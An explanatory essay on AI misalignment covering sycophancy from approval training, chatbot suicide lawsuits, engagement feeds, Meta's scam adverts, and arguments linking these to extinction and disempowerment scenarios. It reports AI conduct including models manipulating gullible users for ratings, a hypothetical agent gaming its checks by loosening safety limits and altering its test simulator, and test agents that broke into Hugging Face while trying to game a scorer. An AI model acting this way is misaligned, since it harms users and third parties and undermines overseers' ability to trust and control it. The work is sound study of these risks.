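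The model behaved this way even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. To see why, suppose that 98 of every 100 users approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone honest advice gets 98 approvals, but one that can tell the users apart can get all 100 by encouraging only those two. The average rating rises by two points, and most users never see the harmful answers, so a company watching its averages could easily miss them.

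Adding ordinary safety training had little effect on the model's harmful behaviour but improved its results on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment shows that optimising for approval can cause sycophancy and worse, but it did not measure how often this happens in real products. Language models played the users, and their background descriptions included hints about which users were gullible. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. Real developers also combine approval with other reward signals, as OpenAI did.

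Using Anthropic's data, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, but many do not notice that they have been misled.

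The researchers then tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, a method called best-of-n sampling. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. Optimising for a broader reward signal can therefore avoid making the problem much worse, but in this case it did not correct the problem either.

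Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models tended to repeat a user's views even before any reinforcement learning. They may learn this from human writing, in which people often agree with each other. Optimising for approval probably adds to the tendency, but no published experiment on a commercial chatbot has measured by how much.

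### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for several years before using it. Even if that is accurate, other answers in the same conversations could have done harm.

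The sycophantic update cannot explain this case, because Raine died about two weeks before its release. His parents' complaint is about GPT-4o in general, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024.

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with 12 others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December, there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

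One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). In another suit, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

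A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before the deaths. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling concerned overlap with a state court case. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

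State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also present sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, raise engagement and make people dependent. That allegation goes well beyond OpenAI's account of the April update, which describes a mistake. The states might win on their main accusation without proving that sycophancy injured anyone.

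The families' cases were still pending in early December 2026 and had produced only procedural rulings. To link a death to training on users' approval, a plaintiff would have to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the death, that they were sycophantic, and that this training made them so. A court could find OpenAI liable without deciding whether the training caused the sycophancy, for example because the company failed to warn users or because its safeguards broke down in long conversations. OpenAI's internal training records would be the most useful evidence, if the plaintiffs obtain them.

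Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have faced similar claims. In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death.

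### Comfort now and possible costs later

Companion apps can also help people. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in a series of experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the benefit recurred each day over a week. Chatbots are available at night, cost little and do not gossip, which matters to people who are ashamed of a problem or cannot find a therapist.

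Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that current training captures benefits like these but misses harms that take months to appear. They use the term "alignment myopia" for relying on what users prefer in the moment as a guide to what is good for them over time. A companion chatbot that never disagrees may relieve loneliness at first but later make human relationships seem tiresome. A tool that writes a student's essay earns a good rating, although the student may learn less.

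The evidence in this review of other research is uneven. Some long-term harms have direct support. For example, a year-long study of cancer specialists found that their expertise declined after early gains in productivity. Other harms, such as a weakening of collective grief and solidarity, are mostly speculative. Denton and colleagues say that training is not the only cause of these risks, and that long-term effects are hard to trace to particular model behaviour. They also report that companion chatbots can improve long-term wellbeing among people who already have a moderate number of social ties.

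Even the longest trials are short. In a four-week randomised study from MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT every day. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Research on social media and teenagers has the same problem.

OpenAI responded to the April episode by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but Denton and colleagues warn that developers of recommender systems tried something similar and often ended up measuring long-term value by whether users kept coming back. Someone who depends on a flattering chatbot would count as a success by that measure. Training a model for users' long-term good also risks paternalism, since someone at the company must decide what is good for people who may disagree.

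### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, but many users protested that they missed its personality, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. The protests and the reversal support Cheng and colleagues' argument that companies have little commercial reason to remove sycophancy, though the reported fall shows that developers can reduce it.

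The evidence from Claude points the other way, though it measures something broader. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the increase. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

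All these figures describe models that developers have since replaced. Cheng and colleagues' 49% figure includes GPT-4o, so it does not measure the chatbots of December 2026. Repeating their test on current models would require only the same prompts and a way to classify the answers.

### How much harm, and compared with what

A great many people are exposed to sycophantic advice. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they have serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice. For most of them, the likely harm is modest, such as an apology they never make. A much smaller number may come to believe in a conspiracy or lose touch with reality, and the lawsuits allege that some died. Nobody has a reliable count of people seriously harmed by a chatbot's answers.

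The evidence for the proxy's role is stronger here than in research on teenagers and social media feeds, but weaker than for the hospital risk score. OpenAI could measure that role directly by training two copies of a model, one with the thumbs-up signal and one without, and giving each to a random group of users. Because ratings alone would be a poor way to compare them, the company would also need to ask people weeks later whether the advice had turned out well.

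The realistic alternative to a chatbot depends on the user. Someone who could discuss a quarrel with a wise friend may be worse off taking it to a sycophantic chatbot, while someone with nobody to talk to may be better off with an imperfect chatbot than with none. The comparison is simpler for developers, because they can offer a less sycophantic version of the same product. OpenAI already had one in April 2025 and switched back to it in about a day.

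## Is it misalignment when a system does what its owner asked?

OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users, because the company did not want that behaviour. A feed that keeps people scrolling, by contrast, usually does what its owner asked. Whether such a feed is misaligned depends on whose aims count, and people who use the term "misaligned" often don't say whose they mean.

### Four meanings of alignment

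A system can be aligned with any of the following:

- The developer's intention: it does what the people who built it meant it to do.
- The owner's interest: it benefits the organisation that runs it.
- The user's considered interest: it gives people what they would want after thinking it over. For a risk score, the people who matter here are those it scores.
- Society's interest: its overall effects are good, including its effects on people who never use it.

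Suppose a navigation app sends thousands of drivers through a small village to save each of them three minutes. The app does what its developers intended, its owner earns money, and the drivers get home sooner. If the traffic harms the villagers more than it helps the drivers, the app is misaligned only with society's interest. The developer and the owner can also be different organisations, as when hospitals used the cost-based health score that a software company had built.

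People also disagree about what a system should follow. Großmann cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A streaming service that fills someone's evenings with crime shows may satisfy that person's preferences without serving their interests.

Intentions are especially hard to establish because nobody can observe them directly. Großmann notes that the word can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After something goes wrong, almost anyone can describe the harm as unintended. Großmann therefore recommends judging a system against aims set beforehand, much as courts in negligence cases ask what a person could have known at the time. Some companies had put such aims in writing, including OpenAI, whose published rules discouraged sycophancy, and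 Meta, whose advertising rules banned scams.

### The case for a wide definition

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues for judging systems by people's welfare and defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between what a system optimises and what people want, need or value. On this view, a feed can "perform as designed" and still be misaligned.

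Lerman describes three mechanisms that work together. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system that learns from behaviour mostly learns what provokes a reaction. The content it shows people then affects their behaviour, which becomes its next training data. Across millions of users, this loop can produce effects that nobody chose, such as polarisation or mistaken beliefs about what other people think.

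This feedback loop can occur without personalisation. In the MusicLab experiment of 2006, participants chose songs by unknown artists from a list ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but which songs succeeded varied widely between groups with identical starting conditions. Quality, as judged by listeners who could not see the rankings, was a poor guide to popularity.

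Lerman's definition implies that three popular remedies will fail. Collecting more data about clicks does not reveal what people value. More accurate prediction may make matters worse, since the system gets better at pursuing the wrong objective. Transparency alone does not help, because people who know how a feed holds their attention can still spend longer on it than they want to. Lerman concludes that protecting some values requires legal or technical limits on optimisation itself.

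The health score supports the point about prediction, since a perfect forecast of cost would still have ranked many Black patients too low. The argument is weaker when it attributes polarisation and the decline in young people's mental health to the same mechanisms. Lerman acknowledges that the effect on mental health is disputed, and experiments on feeds have mostly found small effects or none. The paper offers a framework and a research agenda but reports no new test of whether the three mechanisms cause these harms.

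### The case for looking at the institution

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) objects to judging an algorithm apart from the organisation that uses it. The essay is about systems that make decisions about people, such as risk scores, and it criticises the study of algorithmic fairness, which compares error rates and similar statistics between groups. Narayanan thinks these statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

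Narayanan asks readers to imagine that COMPAS, the score used in American courts, had shown no racial disparity. Jailing people for crimes they might commit would still be open to serious objections, and defendants would still struggle to challenge a score they could not understand. Automated hiring tools raise a similar problem. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders check whether the tools predict job performance. Journalists found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised a candidate's score on one video-interview tool. Narayanan believes that such tools demean applicants even if they treat every group alike.

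The clearest evidence for his position comes from Kentucky, where a risk score for defendants awaiting trial helped White defendants more than Black ones. The disparity arose because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, so nobody could have predicted it by examining the score alone. Within the same county, Black and White defendants saw similar increases in release.

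Narayanan traces most harm from these systems to three causes that better statistics cannot remove. Some institutions were failing before they adopted an algorithm. Others gave people no real chance to appeal, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. In the remaining cases, people disagree about what is fair. In 2016, for example, White residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency. Narayanan argues that the public, not scholars, should decide how far a company must correct for past injustice.

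The objection also applies to misalignment, though misalignment is not the same as unfairness. If the effect of a score depends mainly on judges, appeals and budgets, calling the score misaligned may draw attention to the wrong part of the system.

### Institutions choose the objective

The weakness in this objection is that the objective is also part of the institution. Somebody decided that a hospital's score would predict cost and that tax auditors would look for overclaimed credits. When researchers changed only those targets, the people selected changed considerably. A target is a decision about what the organisation wants, written in a form software can use, rather than a statistical property of a finished model, like an error rate.

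Narayanan's essay supports much of this reply. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed in 1959 that officials rarely agree on their values before they choose a policy. Only after comparing a few options and settling on one do they discover, for example, how much they value speed over accuracy. But an algorithm needs its goals at the start. If officials cannot supply them, engineers may choose whatever target is technically convenient, such as past medical costs.

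Having to write goals down can also be an advantage, since a written objective is easier to examine and change than the habits of a hundred caseworkers. Narayanan wants public bodies to develop ways of setting goals that reflect a compromise between the people affected and that the public can understand. He warns that this often does not happen. In organ transplants, for example, algorithms have given more weight to maximising benefit than to other ethical considerations, apparently without much public debate.

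Institutions and objectives therefore both matter, and changing a target helps most when the institution wants the change.

### Adverts for people who click on scams

Meta's advertising system is a harder case because the company earned money from the harm. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents written between 2021 and 2025. According to the documents, a fraudulent advert reached users roughly as follows:

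1. Someone opened an advertising account.
2. Meta's software estimated the chance that the advertiser was a fraudster. The company banned advertisers only if this estimate was at least 95%.
3. The remaining advertisers competed in an auction. From 2024, likely fraudsters had to pay more to win.
4. Meta's personalisation system showed the winning adverts to people who seemed likely to be interested. Anyone who clicked on a scam was likely to see more scams.

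The last step uses clicks as a proxy for interest. A person who clicks on a false investment offer because they are worried about their savings looks the same in the data as a satisfied customer. The system then shows more scams to the people most likely to fall for them.

The 95% threshold is a different kind of choice. A company that wanted to minimise the total cost of its mistakes would ban an advertiser when:

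chance of fraud × cost of a fraudster who stays > chance of honesty × cost of banning an honest advertiser

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so the rule makes sense if wrongly banning one honest business is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as bad as letting one fraudster stay. The higher auction prices make the real policy somewhat less lenient. This rule would ban none of 100 advertisers with an estimated 90% chance of fraud, though about 90 of them would be fraudsters if the estimates were accurate. Victims would probably weigh the two mistakes differently.

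Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. It also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. These figures measure exposure and income, not losses to victims, but other evidence suggests that the losses are large. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, including those that used fake profiles and hijacked accounts as well as paid adverts.

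Meta also limited enforcement, according to the documents. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk, so it would have recovered that amount in less than two months. According to one document, the company's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

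A second Reuters investigation, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, found that banned adverts, including scams, produced about 19% of Meta's revenue from advertisers in China in 2024. A special enforcement team cut that share to 9% in half a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. This comes closer than Meta's internal research on teenagers does to showing that managers gave up a workable fix to protect revenue.

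Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view", that the 10.1% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate adverts, and that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit. He denied that the company acted only when forced. He also said that the team in China was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had ordered staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Stone said that user reports of scam adverts fell by 58% over 18 months, and that the higher auction prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue.

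Meta (2026) announced in March that it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. By the end of 2026, it also plans to get 90% of its advertising revenue from advertisers whose identity it has verified, up from 70%. When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta replied that verification worked best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

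Personalising adverts probably makes the harm worse, but nobody outside Meta knows by how much. Fraudsters would still find victims if Meta showed adverts at random. Meta could measure the difference by ignoring clicks on suspected scams when it chooses adverts for a random group of users, then counting how many of them lost money.

### Five cases compared

The table shows how far each system was aligned in each of the four senses. The last row is HMRC's child benefit scheme, which involved no machine learning.

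| Case | Developer's intention | Owner's interest | Interest of users or people scored | Society's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No: OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy | Partly: testers liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it | No, for people it misled | Probably not |
| Cost-based health score | Partly: it predicted cost well, but was meant to measure illness | Partly: predicting avoidable cost would have suited hospitals better | No, for sick patients it ranked too low | No |
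| Engagement-ranked feed | Mostly: it raised engagement | Mostly, at least in the short term | Partly: people liked much of it, but not its political posts | Disputed |
| Meta's advertising system | Partly: it predicted clicks, but Meta's rules banned scams | Mostly, while income exceeded penalties | No, for people it showed more scams | No |
| Travel-records rule | Partly: it found ineligible families, but more eligible ones | Partly: it saved money, but HMRC had to suspend and redesign the scheme | No, for about 14,400 eligible families | Disputed |

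Only the GPT-4o update clearly went against its developer's intention, so it is the one certain case of misalignment under Narayanan and Kapoor's narrow definition, although there is a good case for including the health score. Judged by the interests of users or of the people scored, every system in the table failed at least some people.

The claim that misaligned AI already does serious harm therefore relies mostly on the wider meanings. Those meanings are legitimate, but they describe a problem that is not peculiar to AI. The travel-records rule fails its claimants as clearly as any trained model in the table, and Steven Kerr's 1975 essay described much the same problem in organisations. But trained systems can pursue a poor objective more cheaply, for more people and with more precision than a fixed rule can. The advertising system, for example, can predict which individuals are most likely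 to click.

### When better measures help and when the law matters more

The four meanings are useful mainly because they suggest different remedies. Developers who chose a poor measure by mistake usually want to correct it, and better targets and tests can help. The health score is the best example, because its vendor helped find a better target. The GPT-4o update is also mostly a case of this, although the protests when OpenAI later retired the model suggest that the company also has a commercial reason to please users.

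Better measures do little to reduce harm when the owner already knows about it and profits from it. Meta had a measure of fraud and chose how strictly to act on it. Its staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, according to a third Reuters report, republished by Carrier Management (2025). Based on 2024 revenue, that loss would be about $7.9 billion, far more than the fines the company expected.

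Taiwan's regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each scam advert from an unverified advertiser. Meta complied with the verification requirement after its staff worked out that the fines could exceed all its profits in Taiwan. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's government reports that adverts for investment scams fell by 96%, though it had also begun scanning adverts itself and collecting reports from the public.

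However, Meta's system then showed the blocked adverts more often to people in other countries. One internal document acknowledged that the harm would move there along with the revenue. The software was still selecting the best available audience, and one country's rule had removed only part of it. National laws may therefore shift some of the harm to other countries unless enough countries adopt them or Meta changes what its system optimises.

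Competition has had some effect. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020, and Meta's staff noted that this was raising expectations of the whole industry. But few people choose a social network because its adverts are honest, and competition for attention can make feeds worse.

Liability is also uncertain, though the threat of it can change a product's design, as in the settlement over young users that Hutchinson (2026) describes in *Meta settles landmark lawsuit for $18B*. Victims of fraudulent adverts have had less success. A federal judge dismissed one such suit in June 2026 (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). Another judge rejected a proposed class action because federal securities law barred the claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In September, Meta asked a court to dismiss a further case, arguing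 that it had never promised the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading advert from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

Stricter liability would have drawbacks too. If Meta banned 1,000 advertisers that each had an 80% chance of being fraudulent, it would stop about 800 fraudsters but also cut off about 200 honest businesses. Legislators can reasonably prefer that outcome, but they would need to give those businesses a quick way to appeal.

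Engagement-ranked feeds need both kinds of remedy. Some alternative rankings slightly reduced polarisation with little loss to the platforms, but hiding toxic posts cut the time people spent on Facebook. A company that depends on advertising has little reason to hide such posts unless a regulator requires it or users demand it.

Neither diagnosis fits the travel-records rule well. Nobody made a private profit from it, and parents had no competing provider of child benefit to turn to. Adding a payroll check and a month's notice appears to have helped, and Narayanan thinks debates about algorithms neglect procedural protections of this kind.

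## Are present failures and extinction scenarios the same problem?

A platform can change what its feed rewards, and a hospital can replace a risk score, but in most extinction scenarios people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems harming them. Some researchers think both problems come from the same gap between what a system pursues and what people want, and that this gap becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable and control more. Others think extinction would require abilities and aims that no feed or risk score has. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and their behaviour gives some support to each view.

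### Getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) makes the best-known argument for continuity between present failures and extinction scenarios. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can quickly score the result. Machine learning widens this gap, since it can try far more strategies than people can. Christiano expects companies to end up profiting by manipulating their customers, and police forces to reduce complaints by suppressing them.

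He thinks people will cope for a while by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Several present cases fit this, including the hospital risk score, for which researchers found a better target. But he expects the systems to eventually become too complex for people to understand. Repairing them would then also depend on trial and error guided by something easy to measure, and many other systems pursuing simple goals would work against large reforms. In a small example of this, Meta's advertising system moved scam adverts to other countries when Taiwan's rules blocked them.

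The second half of Christiano's essay describes a different danger. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would also score well, because good results would gain it influence by leading people to rely on it more. If developers favoured systems that seemed trustworthy, they would be rewarding the appearance of trustworthiness. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

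Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, doubted in the same discussion that a slow decline could last. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like Facebook's efforts to maximise clicks, while people who had lost the power to undo them would soon lose nearly everything. Seven years later, platforms still rank feeds by engagement. The evidence that this ranking does serious harm is disputed, and people may have left it in place for that reason, so its persistence is weak evidence against Shulman.

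### Gradual routes to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe results from a sudden large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up.

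Under the accumulative hypothesis, present harms contribute directly to existential risk. Kasirzadeh's survey of social risks includes manipulation, misinformation and discrimination, and cites the study of the hospital risk score. She then imagines a world in 2040 where manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations worsen one another. The scenario is a thought experiment, and its most dangerous parts, such as engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, have little to do with feeds or risk scores. She also accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. Her argument gives a reason to study how harms interact, but it does not establish that a biased hospital score makes collapse more likely.

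*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour about 60%. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, and that reason would weaken if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI companies' profits.

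Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce people's influence. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to companies whose AI decides faster. People could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence it. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Each one could do exactly what its owner wants while people as a whole lose influence, so aligning systems with their developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

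In the model of moreish feeds by Kleinberg and his co-authors, users stop opening a feed if it becomes bad enough, which limits how much harm the platform can profitably do. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such limits will weaken as AI systems do more of the producing and buying. They say recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive. But today's platforms still need people to use them and to buy from their advertisers, so the existing evidence about feeds is a poor guide to an economy that can do without those people.

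*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes the danger worse, when people also organise, resist and change the rules. Taiwan's fines and the lawsuits against Meta support this objection. However, public pressure doesn't always push towards safety, as the protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o showed. Jedlička also expects fear of advanced AI to cause social conflict that could be highly disruptive. Opposition therefore makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it does not guarantee a better outcome.

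### When a flawed objective becomes catastrophic

Two mathematical papers from 2026 analyse when an imperfect objective leads to disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a system whose objective depends only on outcomes, not on how the system reaches them. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The system then learns how its surroundings work and finds the best possible way to pursue that objective.

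A system that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A highly capable system with a random objective is much worse, because it could rearrange the world into almost anything and, under the model's assumptions, most possible outcomes are nearly worthless to people. In the model, an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two extremes.

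The main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to keep a fully capable system above the threshold:

information needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the average chance that a capable system could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. D grows roughly with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by a matters because any one safe outcome a designer describes may be impossible to achieve, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

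The result depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the model's baseline for a random objective is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the theorem requires at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than this, or if almost none of them can be relied on to be achievable.

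The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement could be just as large. But today's language models generalise widely from their training, so this assumption is probably the most open to challenge. The theorem also doesn't cover an objective that people keep correcting, or a model that has finished training and no longer explicitly optimises anything.

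In the earlier example, a website chose articles by a proxy with very large errors, and heavy selection left it with roughly the value of a random article. This was disappointing but harmless, because the site could choose only among articles that already existed. In the new model, heavy optimisation can similarly leave people with roughly the value of a random outcome. That is a disaster, because an agent that can run programs, spend money or control equipment has many more ways to go wrong.

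Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that runs software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and the software passes its tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could raise its score by loosening the safety limits that trigger them and altering the simulator used to test the software. An incompetent agent could do little damage. The paper also proves that a suitably limited agent can be better than no agent, even with a crude objective. This fits the language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which moderate optimisation helped and further optimisation did harm.

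Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether checking a system's values before release could rule out disaster. They imagine an AI system that controls two railway switches, each with two settings. The system agrees with people about three of the four combinations but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains crash, so it will choose the crash if it optimises fully. With 20 switches, there are more than a million combinations, and a system that agrees with people on all but one of them could still cause a crash. When possible states vary continuously, a check of this kind can exclude every catastrophic objective only if it requires perfect agreement.

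This result shows only what is possible. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the objective they construct is not very natural, and they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the known ways in which proxies fail do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always reduces performance on the real goal. The mathematics therefore links present failures to extinction scenarios only conditionally. The same gap between proxy and real goal could become catastrophic if a system optimises hard enough over enough options and its objective is wrong in the places that matter.

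### What feeds and risk scores lack

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree but doubts that this leads to catastrophe. He examines the idea that AI systems with many different goals will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. He replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause extinction, a system would have to value something so highly, or people so little, that it accepted removing humanity from power.

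Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions better than older thought experiments assumed. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that such a model would not take a badly worded goal literally. But a model's answer to a question can differ from what it does during a long task that is scored on its result.

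Feeds and risk scores appear to differ from the systems in extinction scenarios in four ways, and these differences vary in strength:

- They do not plan. This is largely true. A risk score produces a number, and most feeds rank posts by predicted reactions. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning over long periods could plan in a limited sense, but researchers have shown this mainly in simulations.
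- They do not resist correction. The software doesn't, but people who benefit from it may. Companies appeal against court orders, and users complain when they lose a product they like. A court can still fine a company or order it to change, whereas a fine would have no hold over an AI system running on computers that nobody could find.
- People can switch them off. This is true in a technical sense. It may become less true in practice if an office dismisses the staff who used to do the work.
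- People can measure and repair their harms. This holds for the hospital risk score, but only because outside researchers had unusual access to the data. Nobody has measured how much ranking by engagement harms teenagers.

The first two differences support Thorstad's position most strongly. The other two describe current circumstances, which could change without any AI system acquiring a desire for power.

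### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, are much harder to classify. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. An agent passed a task if it retrieved a piece of data that served as proof of success. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 began to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

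These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. In their recorded reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the data in the intended way. They attacked another company while trying to pass a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not built.

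This happened during testing. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release, and the models lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage to Hugging Face was limited. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted in the same article, said that such tests had been normal for years, but that models were now capable enough for failures in testing to affect real systems.

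In one respect, the incident was an ordinary proxy failure. OpenAI wanted to measure cybersecurity skill, but the agents pursued the score. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking treats flattering a user and tampering with an evaluator as two ways to exploit the same gap between a reward and what developers want. In an article published by the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Ann Dooms, a professor there, blames a poor reward function and serious engineering mistakes. She warns that talking about agents as if they were people protects OpenAI from criticism. Her explanation suggests that a familiar fault had wider effects because the systems were more capable and OpenAI had not contained them properly.

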